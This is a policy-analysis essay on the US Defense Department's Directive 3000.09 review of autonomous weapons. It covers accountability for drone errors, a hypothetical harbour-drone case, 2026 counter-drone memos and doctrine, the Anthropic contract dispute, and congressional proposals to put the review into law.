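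Military doctrine already holds commanders accountable for decisions they didn't make. Hepworth and colleagues cite Australian doctrine, in which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability, and exercises them by leading and making decisions. Under mission command, the approach most Western militaries say they follow, a commander sets an operation's purpose and acceptable risk and trusts subordinates to make local decisions, but remains accountable for the result.

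A drone differs from a human subordinate, however. Hepworth and colleagues give machines a "Yes and No" on several principles of mission command because the answer depends on the machine's abilities and role. A lieutenant who misjudges a target can explain the mistake and be punished for it, but when a drone misjudges one, only the people around it can be held to account.

Robert Sparrow's argument in *Killer Robots* (2007) centres on who could be responsible if a highly autonomous weapon committed an atrocity. The programmers may have warned of the weapon's limits, and can't control the choices of a machine built to make its own. The commander's order did not determine what the machine did. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, since just war requires that someone be responsible for the deaths.

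His argument is strongest for machines that choose their own reasons for acting, but the directive's weapons are more limited. A drone that hunts one class of launcher in a marked area can make a mistake, but it can't decide to change sides. The commander chose the area and the hour, and the reviewers accepted the error rate, so people made most of the decisions that matter. The remaining gap is larger for a weapon with a broad mission because the commander's order determines less of what happens. This is a reason for reviewers to approve narrow missions even when the software could handle wider ones.

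Forces generally use weapons as the reviewers approved them, but this depends on commanders knowing the approved limits. An officer who takes over another unit's drones may have the manual but never see the approval. Reviewers could require the software to enforce the most important limits, for example by preventing the drone from arming outside the approved area.

### Who can make them answer

After an accident, the person who last touched the controls is the most likely to face questions. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She examines the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, and argues that blame tends to fall on operators who had only limited control over an automated system, while the system's design escapes much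 of it.

Military law makes this more likely. Operators and commanders serve in uniform and can be court-martialed. The two under secretaries who sign at each stage are civilians, and the usual penalty for a civilian official's bad judgment is dismissal. A weapon can stay in service for decades, so they may have left office by the time it causes a disaster. The Vice Chairman, the only reviewer in uniform, may also have retired by then.

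A named signature at least gives investigators another person to question. The British inquiry into the Tornado that a Patriot shot down in 2003 found eight contributory factors, and assigning responsibility for all of them would require knowing who had accepted each one. If an official had signed a statement that the identification criteria were safe, an inquiry could ask that official why they thought so, but it could not learn much if the file held only a signature.

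The department would also have to want to investigate. Congress can call former officials to a hearing, and the inspector general can examine the file, but the reporting laws don't cover accidents. The directive supports this premise the least of the five. That lack of support also weakens the first premise, because officials who expect no questions later have less reason to be careful.

### The fishing boat in the harbour

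Suppose the Navy fears that small attack boats will rush the ships at one of its bases. It develops a drone that circles over the harbour mouth, recognises attack boats and destroys them. Because the Navy expects jamming, no operator watches the drone or can stop it once it has launched. The exemption for defending bases requires operator supervision, so the drone needs the senior review.

The reviewers approve the drone for wartime use in harbours closed to civilian traffic. In tests, it wrongly attacked one in 1,000 of the non-target vessels it met. About two civilian boats a week stray into a closed harbour, or 104 a year, so the Navy can expect about one mistaken attack every ten years.

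Two years later, another commander moves some of the drones to a port that is still open. About 200 fishing boats pass the harbour mouth each day. At the same error rate, the drones would attack one by mistake every five days, and the true rate may be higher because the tests included few fishing boats. On the third morning, a crew races home ahead of a storm. A drone classifies the fast, low boat as an attacker and sinks it, killing four people.

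The table shows who answers for each decision, first with the review done and then with a waiver in its place.

| Decision | Review done | Review waived |
|---|---|---|
| The drone is good enough to use at all | The three officials who approved it for fielding, relying on the service's tests | The service that tested it, with nobody outside necessarily checking |
| It may be used only in closed harbours | The reviewers, who set the limit | Nobody, unless the waiver or the service set one |
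| The need was too urgent for a review | Nobody had to decide this | The Deputy Secretary, and the official who asked for the waiver |
| Moving it to the open port | The commander, who broke the terms of the approval | The commander, though there may be no terms to break |
| Launching it that morning | The commander, and the operator for what the operator knew | The same |

With the review done, the commander carries most of the blame. The open port is a substantially different environment, so the drone needed a new approval, and the commander should also have known about the fishing fleet. The operator who pressed the launch button could easily become Elish's crumple zone. If the operator had been told the harbour was closed, whoever said so is responsible for the mistake. If the operator saw the fleet on a screen and launched anyway, the operator shares the blame.

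The commander's breach of the rules does not by itself clear the reviewers. They had to check that the drone's design and the plan for its use accounted for risks to vessels that weren't targets. If they knew that drones tend to move between bases, they should perhaps have insisted on a software lock. They are also responsible for how clearly they wrote the limit. If they had approved the drone for "harbour defence" without mentioning civilian traffic, the commander could reasonably have thought the approval covered the open port, and much of the blame would shift to the reviewers.

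The case is harder if the commander used the drone only in a closed harbour and checked that the fleet was ashore before launching, but one boat had missed the warning and the drone made the mistake that the tests had predicted. Nobody may have done anything wrong. Sparrow might say that this is his gap, because four people are dead and nobody is to blame. But people can answer for a death without deserving blame for it. The reviewers can explain why they accepted one mistake in ten years, and the commander can explain why the threat that morning justified the launch. The families could challenge either explanation, but they couldn't hear it if the files stayed classified.

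A waiver makes one official easier to identify but leaves that official with less to explain. The Deputy Secretary alone decided to skip the review, but that decision rests on urgency, not on whether the drone can tell a fishing boat from an attack boat. Without the review, there is no independent judgment that the drone was safe enough only for closed harbours. An investigator could still compare the commander's choice with the drone's design, testing and training, but the comparison would be harder and the commander would have a better excuse.

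### When a refusal needs a signature

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 uses signatures in the opposite way, though it doesn't amend the directive. Its title is *Accelerating Employment of Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems to Protect American Airspace Sovereignty*, according to the announcement in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer.

The memo responds to the danger of drones over American installations, which the DoD Inspector General warned the Secretary about in January 2026 in *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). According to the Department of War's summary of the findings, "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left critical sites exposed. The director of the counter-drone task force JIATF 401 had already complained, in the U.S. Army's *JIATF-401 marks 100 days of counter-drone operations*, that people talk about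 the risk of action and neglect "the risk of inaction".

ExecutiveGov reports that, under the memo, anyone who rejects a request to use a counter-drone system must sign an explanation and send it to the task force. Every approval hurdle must have an owner, a deadline and a route for escalation. If another service or agency has already cleared a component or accepted a test result, officials must use that work to speed up their own decision. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Hegseth's reasoning that "self-imposed restrictions" must not delay protection against drones.

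The corrected copy, dated 5 November, kept this approach. Vincent reports that officials must record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Hegseth's corrections removed references to a deputy general counsel for the new manager of unmanned systems, including a line that gave this lawyer a part in coordinating fielding reviews. The General Counsel's office still receives completed legal reviews, but they now go through the legal adviser to the task force, which is responsible for getting counter-drone weapons into use. Pentagon spokespeople did not immediately explain the change.

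The memo and the directive differ in what happens when an official does nothing.

| | Senior review | Counter-drone memo |
|---|---|---|
| An approval needs | Three signatures | The ordinary approvals, or an interim one if tests point to low or manageable risk |
| A refusal needs | Nothing in writing | A signed explanation, sent to the task force |
| Silence | The weapon waits indefinitely | After 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office |

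Under the memo, an official's silence creates a problem for that official but doesn't count as approval. A signature therefore means different things under the two rules. A reviewer who signs under the directive vouches that the weapon meets the directive's conditions, and the service that wants the weapon has to make the case for it. The memo instead requires an official who signs a refusal to make the case against the weapon and vouch that refusing it is safer than approving it.

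The effect on a doubtful official can be large. Suppose a reviewer thinks a weapon has probability p of being unsafe, and would receive blame A for approving an unsafe weapon and blame R for refusing a safe one. A reviewer who cared only about blame would approve when p × A is less than (1 − p) × R, or equivalently when p is below R/(A + R). If a wrong approval brings nine times as much blame as a wrong refusal, the reviewer approves only when p is below 10 per cent. If the memo attached equal blame to both mistakes, the same reviewer would approve on the same evidence whenever p was below 50 per cent.

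Neither threshold is right for every weapon. The same formula gives a reasonable threshold for the public if it uses actual harm instead of blame. For a jammer that might drop a hobbyist's drone into a field, a wrong approval would do little harm, while a wrong refusal could leave aircraft open to attack, so the threshold should be high. For the harbour drone, a wrong approval could kill a fishing crew. A wrong refusal would leave the base with weapons that wait for an operator, which is a real harm but probably a smaller one in an open port, so the threshold should be much lower.

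The memo's supporters have a good point that officials who can block a weapon in senior review by ignoring it never have to explain themselves to the troops who needed it. This is only partly supported by the finding of the inspector general, who blamed unclear policies, not officials who refused too readily. Still, even conscientious reviewers will refuse too often under a rule that counts only the harm from approving a weapon.

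The Pentagon's plans for drones in general also reflect a distrust of approval on paper. Two officials leading the effort to create the Autonomous Warfare Command wrote in October 2026 that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Competitions, exercises and combat performance will help decide which ones the department buys in quantity. These show better than any file whether a drone survives jamming, but combat is the worst place to learn whether it attacks fishing boats. A signature given before fielding is useful because someone has to ask that question while it can still be answered on a test range.

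The department could adopt the memo's best idea and require reviewers to sign written reasons whether they approve or refuse. The senior review's default would not change, so a weapon without all three approvals would still not be fielded. Under this rule, the official who approved the harbour drone would have had to write down why one mistaken attack in ten years was acceptable, and the next commander could have read those reasons before moving the drone.

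## Who can change the rule

Directive 3000.09 binds a colonel who runs a drone programme much more tightly than the leaders of the Pentagon. Neither the colonel nor the colonel's commanders can amend it. An under secretary who reviews weapons can refuse to approve one, but serves under a Deputy Secretary who can waive the review and a Secretary who can order a new rule. The president appoints all three officials and can replace them.

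The directive stops officers from fielding certain weapons without their leaders' knowledge. It restrains the leaders themselves mainly because it takes effort to change. Other offices have to comment on a draft, the defence committees in Congress must be told of the change within 30 days, and reporters compare the versions. A busy leader may leave an inconvenient rule alone, but a determined one can change it quickly. Vincent reported in November 2026 that Hegseth had replaced his own counter-drone memo, and the corrected copy was dated only 38 days after the original.

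Leaders can also change the directive's effect without amending its text. They can revise the doctrine that guides commanders, reorganise the offices that build and use the weapons, or change the terms on which they buy software. They did all three to some extent in 2026.

### The order of 5 June 2026

President Trump ordered an update to the directive in a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 3(a) gave the Secretary 90 days to make the update, and the department must then review the directive every year. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the memorandum's policy for all national security agencies.

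A drafter could cite that policy to keep the senior review as a form of rigorous testing or to remove it as a barrier. Agencies must speed up their use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". They must also test AI rigorously and adopt only systems that are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllable" here means that people can monitor a system and correct it as needed. The memorandum mentions neither the senior review nor the directive's standard of appropriate human judgment. No weapon is publicly known to have gone through the review, so its defenders can say that it has delayed nothing, while its critics can say that it has achieved nothing.

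The memorandum defines the chain of command as the line of people who exercise authority to accomplish a lawful objective. An AI system presumably respects it if it follows the proper commander's orders and stays within them. This is a weaker test than human judgment. A drone that a commander properly ordered to search a whole province for a week would respect the chain of command, although the commander would know very little about whom it might kill.

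The under secretaries and the Vice Chairman who review the weapons are outside the chain of command, which runs from the president through the Secretary of Defense to the combatant commanders. A directive based only on the chain of command could hold a commander responsible for each launch and still drop the independent review of the weapon.

The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's promises on civil liberties as "lip service". The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) warned clients that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. Michael Horowitz, whose office wrote the 2023 text, was less worried. He told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For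 Debate* that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, and that his office had drafted the text to adapt to new technology.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, argued in a letter to Hegseth that the United States could lose its foreign bases if the directive were rewritten too quickly (Gallego, 2026). A weapon that reached troops without enough testing might kill civilians or friendly soldiers in an allied country, and the ally might then restrict American access to its bases or airspace. An enemy would therefore have a reason to manipulate the weapon to cause such an accident. Gallego gave no evidence that any enemy plans this, and he asked whether the department has studied the possibility. The directive already treats enemy interference as a cause of unintended engagements, but his argument adds a reason why an enemy might prefer causing an accident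 to disabling the weapon.

Gallego also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over the original Replicator effort, has staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS interviewed Gallego the following week, but the letter's 26 June deadline had not yet passed.

### No new text by 4 December

The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. Searches on 4 December found no updated directive, so the 2023 text, including the senior review, remains the published rule. The White House memorandum includes the usual clause that it creates no right enforceable in court, so nobody outside the government can use the courts to enforce it.

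The Pentagon could have changed the rule without publishing it. It approved new targeting doctrine in April that became public only in June, when Bloomberg reported it, and the memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days. However, a secret version would work poorly as an instruction for the many programme offices and contractors that have to follow it, and the defence committees would still be entitled to a briefing. A simpler explanation for the lack of a published change is that the draft is late.

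Yearly review of the directive could matter as much as the first update. A weapon's two approvals may be years apart, so a drone approved for development in 2027 and ready for fielding in 2031 could face its last review under a fourth or fifth version of the rule. Yearly review could let the department correct mistakes sooner, but it would also give a service that disliked a condition more reason to wait for the next revision and lobby for a change than it had when revisions came a decade apart.

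### New targeting doctrine

Because the directive leaves "appropriate" human judgment undefined, commanders look to doctrine for what is normal. The Joint Staff's targeting doctrine sets out how American forces decide what to fire at. A new chapter on the future of targeting, added in the April revision, describes current practice as using "human in the loop" systems "in which a human initiates actions". It also describes an expected move to systems in which AI initiates actions and a human monitors them, according to the Bloomberg report that NDTV published.

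The doctrine can't exempt a weapon that goes out to attack from the senior review, even if an operator monitors the weapon. But a service could cite the doctrine as proof that monitoring is the accepted human role, which could change what reviewers consider appropriate.

The doctrine also warns that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their areas. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting cautions that automation can't replace human thinking. A Joint Staff spokesperson described the revision as the result of several years' work, which suggests it isn't simply a product of the current leadership. The previous edition dates from September 2024, and the newest public edition is from 2018.

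The Pentagon told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions," but the department decides which decisions are critical, so a machine could still initiate the others. An official made a stronger claim to NOTUS, citing Directive 3000.09 as the source of the department's position that a person "has always been in the loop" whenever forces use autonomous capabilities. The directive contains no such statement, and the phrase appears in neither version. The official may have described current practice correctly, but the practice can end without a rule change because no written rule requires it.

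The war in Iran gives a reason to doubt that monitoring is enough. Just before the new doctrine, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran. NOTUS, apparently writing about the same strike, reported that the school was labelled as a military facility because of outdated data. People who watch a machine act on a wrong label will catch the mistake only if they have better information than the machine. Some targeting experts instead see such mistakes as a reason for more automation. NDTV describes software that checks a proposed target against public sources such as Google Maps and sends any mismatch to a person. Such software could help human judgment, and the directive doesn't prevent its use.

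Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads Special Operations Command, expects AI to determine targets in the future. At a conference in Tampa, he said that people must first be confident that it will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered", AP reported. The senior review is meant to establish this before the military fields a weapon. Bradley's command oversees the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, so he would be among the first to field such a weapon.

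### The reorganisation of 2026

Hegseth created the single manager for unmanned systems in July 2026. In a speech at the Marine base at Quantico on 30 September, he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters that would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer by 1 October 2027.

A team called Project Agincourt is designing the command. Its chief executive, Owen West, took leave from his post as director of the Defense Innovation Unit. According to Vincent, he and his deputy report directly to Hegseth, and their memo of 30 November 2026 set these dates:

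| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and tell the services to set up careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Consult Congress on giving the command powers to buy equipment and other "service-like authorities" |
| 7 January 2027 | Send the president a choice of commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

The same officials must still sign off on autonomous weapons, but the people who want those weapons now have more direct access to the officials who can override the review. The portfolio manager reports to the Deputy Secretary, who grants waivers, and West reports to the Secretary, who has been ordered to issue the new directive. Emil Michael, who signs off before formal development as Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, took control of the Defense Innovation Unit in 2025, so he may have to judge a weapon whose sponsor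 is ordinarily his subordinate but has direct access to the Secretary.

The plan could also have the same command develop and use the weapons. At present the services develop most of them, and combatant commanders must keep their forces within what the reviewers approved. If a command had its own powers to buy and modify drones, its commander would be checking changes the command itself had made. Special Operations Command, which the directive already lists among the organisations that submit weapons for review, is in a similar position.

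There is a good case for the merger. Officers who will use a drone often know best how it could go wrong, and a commander who chose, bought and launched it could not blame another service for the drone's faults. One headquarters might also classify its weapons more consistently than several services do. These benefits don't require the command to approve its own weapons, and nobody has publicly proposed that it should. The new directive could list the command among the organisations that must submit weapons for review and leave approval to officials outside it.

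Congress has some influence because a new unified combatant command needs its authorisation. The Senate Armed Services Committee included one in its defence bill, but accounts of the provision differ. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the bill would create the command, while Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* described a provision permitting it. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's version would train forces and write doctrine but employ its weapons through other combatant commands. That would keep the weapons' users partly separate from their builder. By December, however, Defense Daily reported that support for the command in the final bill looked tenuous. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the Project Agincourt memo.

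### The Anthropic dispute

According to AP, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, asked the Pentagon for a contract that ruled out using its models for fully autonomous weapons or the surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon can rewrite its directive by itself, but changing a contract normally takes both sides, so these limits would have lasted as long as the contract, even if the directive changed. The limit on weapons would also have been stricter than the directive, which allows fully autonomous weapons once the reviewers approve them.

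On 9 January, Hegseth told the department to demand that its AI suppliers allow any use the Pentagon deemed lawful. He later insisted that Anthropic do so. The Arms Control Association reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that removed safeguards, which suggests that the Pentagon had previously accepted some limits. Trump then tried to bar Claude from every federal agency, and Hegseth tried to have Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems. Anthropic sued, and AP's June account of the lawsuit reports no ruling. Since the suit followed those two measures, a victory for Anthropic would not necessarily restore any limit on autonomous weapons.

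Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about less than the language of their dispute suggests. Anthropic supplied AI for the Pentagon's classified networks, including for operations in Iran, and NOTUS reported that Claude had helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war. The company objected to removing the person who makes the final decision to use force. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for that, a claim that testing could support or refute.

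The Pentagon has a strong argument against letting a supplier set the limit. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and a commander in the middle of an operation needs to know that the software will keep working. The White House memorandum adopts this view and requires agencies to make sure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

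The weak point in the Pentagon's position is the word "lawful". The directive is a policy, not a statute, so a weapon that skipped the senior review could still be lawful under the law of war. The department would be breaking its own rule, but a supplier that had agreed to "any lawful use" would have no grounds to object. Anthropic's proposal also has a weakness, because it would have covered only Anthropic's models and the memorandum tells agencies to buy from several suppliers. If one company refuses to let its software choose targets, the department can use another that agrees.

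The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policy. Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Agencies may make exceptions for a set period of up to a year, and the head of the agency must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. The Deputy Secretary's waiver of the senior review has no such time limit.

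### What a promise to follow the directive is worth

A company could accept "any lawful use" and ask the Pentagon to promise in return that it will follow Directive 3000.09. The value of the promise would depend on how the contract referred to the directive. The table compares how four possible clauses would work if the department later abolished the senior review.

| Clause | Effect once the review is gone |
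|---|---|
| The department may make any lawful use of the software | None, because the clause never required a review |
| The department will follow the directive as amended, or its current policy | The company loses the protection on the day the new version takes effect |
| The department will follow the directive as it stood on 25 January 2023 | The old review still applies to this company's software, with its exemptions and its waiver |
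| The software will not select targets unless an operator has approved them | The limit continues unchanged |

The second clause is little more than a promise that the department will follow its own directive, although a breach of the directive would also be a breach of contract while the directive is in force. The third is better but awkward, because the department would have to keep three reviewers and a Working Group for one supplier's products, and would probably ask to renegotiate. The third clause also allows a weapon to go ahead with a waiver. Only the last clause protects the company from changes in policy, and it is close to what Anthropic sought.

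All four are hard to enforce. A company usually can't see how forces use its software on a classified network, so it may never learn of a breach. If it does, it can complain or sue, but the memorandum is meant to ensure that the company can't switch the software off. The clauses that protect a company most are also the most likely to count as conduct inconsistent with the administration's policy.

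Congress may also find it harder to learn about such breaches from the companies. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work with the executive branch, Crowell & Moring reported. Contractors must withhold communications that the administration deems protected by executive privilege. An engineer who knew that a drone had an unapproved autonomous mode would find it harder to tell a committee.

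### Writing the review into law

Congress could pass the rule as a statute, which the Pentagon could not change on its own. The House and Senate chose different methods in their defence bills for fiscal year 2027, and several senators introduced separate bills.

| Proposal | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee's defence bill, S. 4784 | Write the existing review process into law and add requirements on supervision, records and testing | Approved in committee by 18 votes to 9 in June, then blocked on the Senate floor in July |
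| House defence bill, section 1513 | Tell the Pentagon to update its own policy on autonomous and AI-enabled systems | Passed the House in July |
| S. 4697, from Adam Schiff | Set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Sent to the Armed Services Committee on 8 June |

According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate text largely follows a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft. It also includes parts of a bill by Mark Kelly, another Democrat. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes his provision as intended to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. The committee did not set out to stop autonomous weapons, and it urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

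The bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds specific requirements. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an engagement, revert to manual control if something failed, and record the data and logic they used to select targets. The Arms Control Association regards these requirements as an elaboration of the standard, while NOTUS found that the text still did not explain what human judgment would look like. Both have a point, since the bill lists the equipment a person must have but not what the person must consider.

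Read strictly, the supervision requirements would go further than the directive. Reviewers can currently approve a weapon that nobody can call back, such as a drone that hunts for targets where the enemy jams all communications. A law requiring a means of intervention in every weapon might forbid that drone. Supporters may want this result, but it fits poorly with the bill's aim of putting the existing process into law, and the services would probably ask the negotiators to loosen the requirement.

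The House's instruction, like the president's order, leaves it to the Pentagon to write the rule. But in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Madeline Field (2026) sees efforts in both chambers' bills to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

The main argument for a statute is that the officials whom the review restrains could no longer remove it. If the Secretary wanted to drop the third signature, he would first have to persuade Congress. A statute would also solve much of the problem with "any lawful use". Once the law required a senior review, fielding a weapon without one would be unlawful, so contracts with that phrase would not need a special clause to exclude it. Horowitz, despite his confidence in the Pentagon, told NOTUS that a law enshrining the human role in decisions about force is "a great example of a place where Congress could make a difference". *Congress Should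 Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, also urged Congress in October to use the 2027 bill for this purpose.

Even some sympathetic lawmakers worry that the technology changes too fast for legislation. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a new policy could be outdated within six months. That is a good reason to keep error rates and test methods out of a statute, but a weaker reason to leave out the required approvals, because who must approve a weapon doesn't depend on how its software works. Congress also passes a defence act almost every year, so it could correct mistakes about as often as the president wants the directive reviewed.

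Congress can't leave all the details to the department, though. If the law required senior review of "autonomous weapons" and let the department define the term, the department could shrink the review by calling more weapons semi-autonomous. A statute would need at least its own definition, which could use the test of who selects the target, in place since 2012. Congress would also need to revise the exemptions and the waiver, because copying them unchanged into law would make permanent the loose wording on defending uncrewed vehicles and the waiver's lack of a time limit.

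Congress would also have to fund what a statute required, and the administration would have to obey it. The Senate bill would make the operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The administration has disputed Congress's power to direct it on some defence matters, and it is unclear who could sue if the Secretary fielded a weapon without a legally required review.

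Congress may not codify the rule in the 2027 bill. It returned from the November elections with little time to finish the bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and both versions expire on 3 January. Codification would then have better prospects in one respect, because Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, as Greenberg Traurig notes. The president could still veto a bill that took away his power to change the rule. By mid-November Democrats had won at least 255 House seats and, with their independent allies, at least 55 Senate seats. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, so they would need a substantial number of Republicans.

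The new majorities can also use drone funding to press for the review. The president's 2027 request put $53.6 billion for the Drone Dominance initiative into a part of the budget that Republicans hoped to pass on a party-line vote, according to Legal 500. By early December, Defense Daily reported that this route no longer appeared viable. If so, the Pentagon will need ordinary spending bills to buy drones on that scale, and Democrats could make their votes for those bills depend on keeping the three signatures.
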